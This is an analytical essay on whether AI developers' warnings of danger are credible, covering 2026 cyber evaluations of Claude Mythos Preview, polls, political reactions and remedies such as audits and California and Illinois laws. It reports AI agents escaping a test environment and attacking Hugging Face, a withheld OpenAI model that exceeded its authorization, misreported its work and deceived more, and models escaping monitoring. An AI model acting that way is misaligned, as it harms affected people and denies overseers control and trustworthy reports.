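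Britain's government did have access to the model, and its AI Security Institute published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The testers began with separate exercises in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

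They then placed the model in a simulated company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so this failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

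The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and the testers did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The testers had also told it to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site digit.fyi, took this to mean that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's claim was true.

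A month later the Institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were ahead of even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

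A second outside check, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests. It finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as capable as Mythos Preview and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI says the two models appeared equal partly because some tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

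Those tests mostly measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a large advance at finding weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses for the same money. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

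These checks support the claim about capability fairly strongly. The claim that general release would be too dangerous also depends on how many criminals would use the model and how quickly defenders would repair their systems, and nobody tested either of these. Epoch AI expects wide availability to lead to many more successful attacks unless defenders repair their systems much faster.

Several audiences took the warning seriously. The companies in Project Glasswing searched their own code and found weaknesses to repair, although they had the model itself and didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, said the model's abilities called for urgent international cooperation, according to Fortune. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, singled out Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking capabilities.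 He had no obvious reason to help Anthropic sell its product, though he may have had his own reasons to stress a foreign threat.

### The September 2026 calls and the "hoax" reply

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. This gave the public a real incident to compare with the warnings.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him.

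President Donald Trump replied two days later in six social media posts. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports that he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and compared it to climate change warnings. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked why AI companies would want regulation that would bankrupt them.

If danger warnings could bring rules that hurt the developers who issue them, that counts against the charge of a hoax. In the two-state model, the receiver can believe a developer that would lose by raising a false alarm. A sceptic can answer that the rules might hurt smaller rivals more, or that the companies did not expect any rules. Congress appeared deadlocked at the time, and a company loses very little by calling for rules that will never pass.

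Share prices fell during the alarm, which is some evidence against the idea that alarm is reliably good for business. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, so the fall does not show how their own investors reacted.

House Speaker Mike Johnson explained the President's remark with a version of Aesop's fable. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying that "we've all seen this movie before" and that people would not all be dead in ten years. No ten-year prediction made in 2023 or later has expired, so he was treating the warnings as false alarms before anyone could know whether they were, though he may be right about the ten years.

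Trump did not reject every precaution. Two weeks after his posts, he met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

### Arguments over the developers' motives

Kayser-Bril, who works for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Even the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, whereas AI executives play it up. He thinks this helped them in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, because talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. Von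 der Leyen praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech in which she repeated the extinction statement, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that executives saw that the warnings helped them and kept making them.

The timing fits his account, but it does not show that the warnings caused the later leniency. The final Act also placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which would be an unexpected result of a campaign to escape regulation.

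He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed it. This is a fair reason to give their words less weight. Still, a company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to stop while continuing to develop models. Stopping despite that risk would have made their call more convincing.

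Olson argues that a company that admits its product is dangerous may gain trust for everything else it says. Studies since the 1940s have found that people who admit the weaknesses of their case are often more convincing, especially to sceptical audiences. This explains how a warning could help sell a product, but it applies equally to true and false warnings.

Serazio notes that an open letter from March 2023 warned of profound risks to humanity in terms much like those Coxon used in 2026. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI between the two warnings. When warnings sound the same at every stage, the audience can learn little from them about whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio thinks such warnings help sell the technology whether or not anyone intends them to.

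The British magazine Prospect complains that journalists have believed AI researchers much too readily, on the assumption that the people who build the technology must know best. This is almost the reverse of a babbling equilibrium. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only response was "Wow". The linguist Emily Bender objects that news coverage leaves out other kinds of expertise, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, fears that rules designed for an imagined future will not address present harms. Their objection would stand even if the developers were sincere, because knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at predicting how society will use it.

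People who take the warnings seriously can point to supporters with less commercial interest in them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely. The British testers had no product to promote, and they confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview. Amodei's fears also predate his company, as Alexander argued. The outside tests are the strongest of this evidence because they concern a particular model.

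Truthout quotes Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, as saying that people cannot really trust anything AI billionaires say but should still accept that their technology is dangerous and demand strict regulation. Her view is useful for interpreting the polls, because someone who holds it would report both distrust of AI executives and fear of AI.

### What the polls measured

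The most relevant polls of 2026 all come from the United States. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll by the magazine The Argument. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a week after Amodei's call. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September, and The Pulse of NH reports one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in October.

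| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 27% say AI is likely to cause human extinction |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | 6% put AI among their top two issues |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm |
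| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | 74% have not much trust, or none, in the leaders of AI companies |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults, with some questions put to half | 33% see a high risk of human extinction |

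The figures for extinction range from 27% to 73% mainly because the questions differ. Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that could happen, and 35 of its 73 points were people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The Argument counted people who thought extinction likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully say both that she is concerned and that extinction is unlikely. She could also want precautions, since 5% is well above the 2% threshold in the running example.

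Roser compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) and finds that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all of them. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

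Most Americans also want restrictions on AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. In the October poll, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 54% of Republicans, a month after the Republican president had called the danger a hoax.

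Republicans are less worried than Democrats. In October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap from September, when 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious. Trump's posts may have widened the gap, but polls taken only after the posts cannot show this. The parties agree more about hacking, the danger that Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack illustrated. 73% of respondents, including majorities across partisan groups, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.

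Public opinion of AI did not clearly shift after the year's warnings. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, before the Mythos announcement. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over a year, though it had already been 40% in 2023. None of these questions is about catastrophe, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers.

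The extinction warnings of 2026 cannot be the original reason people distrust the companies, because the distrust predates them. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 or 2024.

Concern about AI has not made it a priority for voters. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, and about 2% thought extinction likely and did. Voters who expected extinction were evidently about as likely as other voters to give AI priority (7% compared with 5%, though rounding makes both figures approximate).

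Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the national right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but it hurt Republicans badly only after it happened. The Argument took its poll before the Hugging Face attack and the September calls, so AI may have become a higher priority since. Some respondents may also expect extinction only in the distant future, which would help explain why they worry more about other issues today.

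### Message tests

Political consultants have tried to find out which arguments about AI risk change people's minds. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover.

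These explanations come from general psychology, and the extinction message's poor score does not show which is right. The result is also more about the message's subject than the person delivering it. People might respond just as weakly to an extinction warning from a source they trusted completely.

Trippenbach and colleagues published their work in November 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held shortly after the attack. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

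In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable effect on both liberals and conservatives, and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

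This is the closest thing available to a direct comparison between a developer's warning and a visible event, and it fits the theory well. Listeners can dismiss an executive's warning as self-interested, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing security failure.

The evidence is weak, though. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction and replacing an unpopular argument that AI makes people stupid with a more popular one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious didn't need to separate their effects because it was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules.

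In the first round, participants supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives who disliked "more regulation" in general were still open to particular rules. A government may therefore be able to build support for precautions without first convincing people that the developers are telling the truth.

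### Distrust, disbelief and inaction

Distrust of the speaker, disbelief in the danger and failure to act on it can all look like a babbling equilibrium. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in AI company leaders. Disbelief is much less common, with only 25% telling Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about a threat to human survival. Failure to act is common if it means not making AI a priority at elections, but large majorities support safety standards.

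Distrust therefore has not led most people to dismiss the danger. Voters who think extinction is likely hardly rank AI higher as an issue than other voters do, so disbelief does not explain why it ranks so low. Voters who expect extinction may feel that one vote cannot affect the outcome, or may be more worried about prices and wages.

High concern about AI does not prove that voters are listening to developers. Suppose one voter puts the chance of danger at 5% because of films, job losses and the Hugging Face attack, and developers' warnings never change her estimate. She will tell a pollster that she is concerned, even though she is in a babbling equilibrium with developers. Suppose a developer's warning raises another voter's estimate from 0.5% to 1%. He has learned from the warning, but he may still tell the pollster that he is not concerned. A poll that only asks about concern would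 misclassify both voters if it were used to measure whether people listen to developers.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% of respondents had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown and that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. Many of the 55% may have already wanted a slowdown before the companies called for one, and no poll cited here isolates the effect of developers' warnings.

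The Mythos Preview warning does not fit a babbling equilibrium, which also requires warnings to have no connection with the truth. Anthropic claimed a particular capability, government testers found much of it, and some companies acted on the information. Developers' warnings still carry information, at least for specialists who can run their own tests. The response of the conservative groups who heard the executives' warnings in July was closer to a babbling equilibrium, and Trump's posts dismissed the warnings outright. For the public as a whole, the evidence supports only a more modest description, that most people distrust AI companies, fear AI anyway and give it low priority when they vote.

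If most people already want limits on powerful AI, the main harm from distrusting developers may be needless restrictions on harmless systems, as happens in the running example when the prior is above 2%.

Researchers could directly measure the effect of developers' words by showing people the same warning about the same model and randomly attributing it to the developer, a rival company, a university or a government tester. They could compare how likely each group thought the danger was and which precautions it supported. The experiment should also include models that independent testers have found harmless, because people who believe every warning learn no more from them than people who ignore them all.

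## Institutional remedies: costs to the sender and outside checks

A developer that gains from alarm even when its system is harmless will say whatever gets people to take precautions, so rewording a warning about a single system can't make it credible. A remedy has to make a false warning hurt the developer more than it helps, or let someone else check the warning.

### Acts that a false alarm would not repay

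Suppose the receiver heeds a warning only if the developer backs it with a costly act, such as keeping a model off the market. The act costs the developer k_D if the system is dangerous and k_S if it is harmless. A backed warning separates true from false only if

g_D − k_D ≥ 0 > g_S − k_S.

The developer must at least break even when the danger is real, and must lose when it is not. The table applies this condition to the developer with gains of 34 and 4, and to a similar developer that would bear none of the harm, so both its gains are 4.

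| g_D | g_S | k_D | k_S | Net gain if dangerous | Net gain if harmless | Who backs a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 2 | Every developer |
| 34 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 | −6 | Only those with dangerous systems |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Every developer |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | −6 | −6 | Nobody |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 | −6 | Only those with dangerous systems |

A developer that gains 34 when the system is dangerous (g_D) and 4 when it is harmless (g_S) can make its warnings credible with an act that costs 10 in either case, because the act is worth paying for only when the danger is real. Out of 10,000 systems, it would pay 1,000 in total to back its warnings about the 100 dangerous ones, and the receiver's loss would fall from 100,000 to 2,000. If g_D and g_S are both 4, no act that costs the same in both cases can work, because the developer would pay for it in both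 cases if it cost less than 4 and in neither if it cost more. The act then has to cost more when the system is harmless.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that anyone will listen. *Not so cheap talk* (Hertel and Smith, 2011) shows that even when messages are costly, there can be an equilibrium in which everyone sends the least costly one and the receiver learns nothing. But this kind of babbling is easier to break than the ordinary kind. If the act costs 10, a developer with a harmless system would lose 6 by taking it, even if everyone believed the warning. Under the intuitive criterion, which had no effect on cheap talk, the receiver should therefore infer danger the first time it sees the act.

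### Burned money and penalties for lying

Theorists call a sacrifice that costs every sender the same amount "burned money". Austen-Smith and Banks added it to Crawford and Sobel's model in 2000. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their main theorem. They had claimed that senders at the top of the scale could always reveal their information exactly by burning money, without reducing the number of cheap-talk messages available to senders lower down. Kartik's corrected version allows one fewer of those messages, but it still implies that senders can reveal everything by burning enough.

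In the worked example with a bias of 0.1, a developer can reveal a severity of t by burning 0.2 × t, measured in the same units as its losses. If it claimed a slightly higher severity, the extra burning would exactly offset its gain from the extra precaution. The receiver makes no errors, but the developer's average loss is 0.11, of which 0.10 is burned money. It would lose 0.093 under babbling and 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium. This developer would rather be ignored than prove its warnings in this way, so it has good reason to resist any custom that demands large sacrifices. Small sacrifices achieve little, because Kartik proves that as the most a sender can burn shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk.

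A penalty for lying wastes less, because only liars face it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a penalty to the same model. It could come from random audits, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. Kartik finds that almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so a sender who told the truth would make its system seem less dangerous than it is.

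Suppose the penalty for a lie is k times the square of its size. In the worked example, developers then exaggerate by no more than b/k wherever their reports still distinguish one system from another. With a bias of b = 0.1 and k = 2, the limit is 0.05, and doubling k halves it. But nobody can claim a severity above 1, so developers with the most severe systems all make the same top claim, and penalties for lying work least well on the gravest warnings.

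A fine can also punish honest mistakes. Suppose the developer that gains 34 from a true alarm and 4 from a false one has only imperfect evidence, and pays a fine that averages 10 whenever it warns about a harmless system. A false alarm now leaves it 6 worse off, so it will warn only if it thinks danger is at least 15% likely, whereas the receiver would want a warning at 2%. An average fine of about 4.7 would lower the developer's threshold to 2%, but with any fine below 4 it would warn about everything. A legislator is very unlikely to set the fine that precisely, which is a strong reason to exempt warnings that a developer gave honestly and with reasonable grounds.

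### Withheld models and paused training

Anthropic gave up some sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI then dropped GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but fell short of the company's standard for staying within its authorization and telling users clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new launch date. The decision came just before its developer conference.

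One objection is that holding back a model costs little if it was not ready to sell. This has some force for GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra sales a better model would have brought. Sceptics have similarly suggested that Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview before the model was ready, to attract investors.

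The objection weakens the signal without destroying it. Suppose developers withhold every dangerous system and also every harmless one that is not ready to sell, and call all of them dangerous. If 10% of harmless systems are unready, a withheld system is dangerous with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9.2%,

well above the action threshold of 2%. The probability falls below 2% only if about half of harmless systems are unready. An audience can look for evidence on this point, such as whether the company had announced a date, whether customers left for a rival, and how much the model changed before it finally went on sale.

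A warning's credibility also depends on what the company admits. Anthropic's warning advertised its model's remarkable skill at hacking. OpenAI's explanation was much less flattering, because it revealed that the company's newest model was less honest about its work than the old one. In the two-state model, m was probably smaller for OpenAI's announcement, so the company had less to gain from a false alarm. It may still have gained a reputation for caution after its agents' break-ins had hurt its image.

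Withholding a model also removes much of the immediate danger, so the signal is useful mostly for what it leads other people to do about similar models, such as repairing software before a rival releases one.

A pause in training is harder to interpret. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI paused training of some of its capable models while it strengthened safeguards. A pause is expensive if thousands of chips stand idle, but much less so if the company moves them to other work, and outsiders cannot see which happened. The announcement of a pause is therefore close to cheap talk until somebody inside the company can confirm what stopped and for how long.

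### Proof that nobody can publish

A developer that can prove what it knows may not need to make any sacrifice to be believed. In 1981 papers that Kartik summarizes, Grossman and Milgrom each studied senders who can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Both concluded that the audience will take silence as a sign that the evidence is bad for the sender's case.

Suppose a system's severity is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the developer wants people to think it is as high as possible. If no developer published its evidence, the audience would assume the average, 0.5, so developers at 0.7 and 0.9 would publish. The audience would then assume an average of 0.3 for those that stayed silent, so the developer at 0.5 would publish too. That would lower the average to 0.2, and the developer at 0.3 would follow. Only the developer at 0.1 would stay silent, and the audience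 would correctly infer its severity. If developers instead want to seem safe, the same reasoning runs in reverse, and the audience takes silence as a sign of the greatest danger. A developer whose words alone would be babbling may therefore reveal everything when it can offer proof.

The argument fails if developers have an innocent reason for silence. For example, proof that a model can break into banks may include working instructions for doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for not publishing all of its safety evidence, and adds that details of computing power and training could help competitors.

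A claim to have secret proof is itself cheap talk. Suppose 60 of the 100 dangerous systems come with evidence too risky to publish. The developers of those 60 will say so, but so will the developers of all 9,900 harmless systems if they gain from alarm. Then only 0.6% of the systems whose developers claim secret proof are dangerous, less than the prior of 1%.

The argument also requires an audience that can tell strong evidence from weak. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a simulated attack resembles a real one. Developers may also avoid tests whose results they would rather not have. If the audience cannot tell whether a developer has evidence, it cannot infer much when the developer discloses none.

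A trusted tester can solve these problems by examining the evidence privately and publishing a conclusion. If the tester had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its warning would raise the probability of danger from 1% to about 15%.

The tester could also make sacrifices more effective. Suppose a developer deposits 10 with each warning and loses the deposit unless the tester confirms the danger. The deposit costs it 1 on average when the danger is real and 9.5 when it is not. These unequal costs would separate true warnings from false ones even for the developer whose gains are both 4. (A deposit this large would also silence a developer that honestly suspected a danger but was far from sure, just as a large fine would.)

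### Who tests, who pays and who can publish

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the tester | Legal penalty for a false alarm or false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | A government pays, and developers offer their models | None |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses | None |
| White House accord | The companies make the arrangements | None |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer chooses and may pay | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
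| California's ban on false statements | No outside audit required | Up to $1 million |

The British institute, whose tests confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, is the least dependent on developers' money. It can contradict an exaggerated warning as easily as a false reassurance, and it seems unlikely to silence an honest developer because it cannot fine anyone. Its main weakness is that developers cooperate voluntarily, so a developer that wants to hide a danger can withhold its model.

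In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A month later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

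These terms are better than the ones the companies first sought. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that own its shares or depend on it financially. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic still decides whom to admit, while a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away if it dislikes their report.

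Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. A developer with this power could hire several testers and publish only the result it likes. Suppose three testers each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and make mistakes independently. If there were no danger, a developer that wanted to raise alarm would have a 14% chance of getting at least one false warning, compared with 5% from a single tester. A published warning would then imply a 6.6% chance of danger instead of 15%. A developer that wanted to reassure the public would have a 27% chance, instead of 10%, of finding at least one tester that missed a real danger. Announcing every evaluation before it starts would prevent much of this selective publication.

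OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord in September, promising among other things to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation, which may already be poor.

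### Audits and bans on false statements

Illinois will require independent audits, which the accord only encourages. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require annual independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the annual audits begin in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results.

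These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its legal duties, not whether a model is dangerous. Those duties include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could compare the developer's public warnings with its private test results and catch exaggeration as well as concealment. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

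California has had a similar ban on false statements since January 2026, under SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The wording covers both false alarms and false reassurances, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

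A warning falls under the ban only if it concerns catastrophic risk. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A warning that criminals could use a model for hacking, like the one about Mythos Preview, might fall outside this definition. A general prediction that AI will destroy humanity would also fall outside it.

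Enforcement is likely to be uneven too. An accident can expose a false reassurance, but it is very hard to disprove a claim that a model "could" cause a catastrophe. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only over statements by developers with revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The penalty would not deter a company that expected a false alarm to bring in more than $1 million from investors, even if it were certain to be caught. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the legislature considered a maximum of $10 million before reducing it and adding the good-faith exception.

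Even a small penalty might discourage honest warnings. A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, and a reply adds that saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is probably safest. The good-faith exception should protect a developer that has evidence and describes it accurately. Its lawyers may still prefer silence, because it is hard to predict what a court will consider reasonable when experts disagree about the danger.

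Large developers cannot stay completely silent, however, because California and Illinois require them to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. For models they use only internally, they must send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential. A developer that profits from alarming investors might be more honest in confidential reports than in public ones, as long as it does not expect the reports to leak.

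Neither state does as much about a developer that would rather hide a danger. Both require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois, but most incidents count only once someone has been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Both states also protect employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. This protection could matter more than the fines. If a developer has g_D = −1 and g_S = −4, and would lose 30 if an employee revealed a hidden danger, a 5% chance of that happening would add 1.5 to g_D. The developer would then gain 0.5 by reporting the danger itself, and would still have no reason to raise a false alarm.
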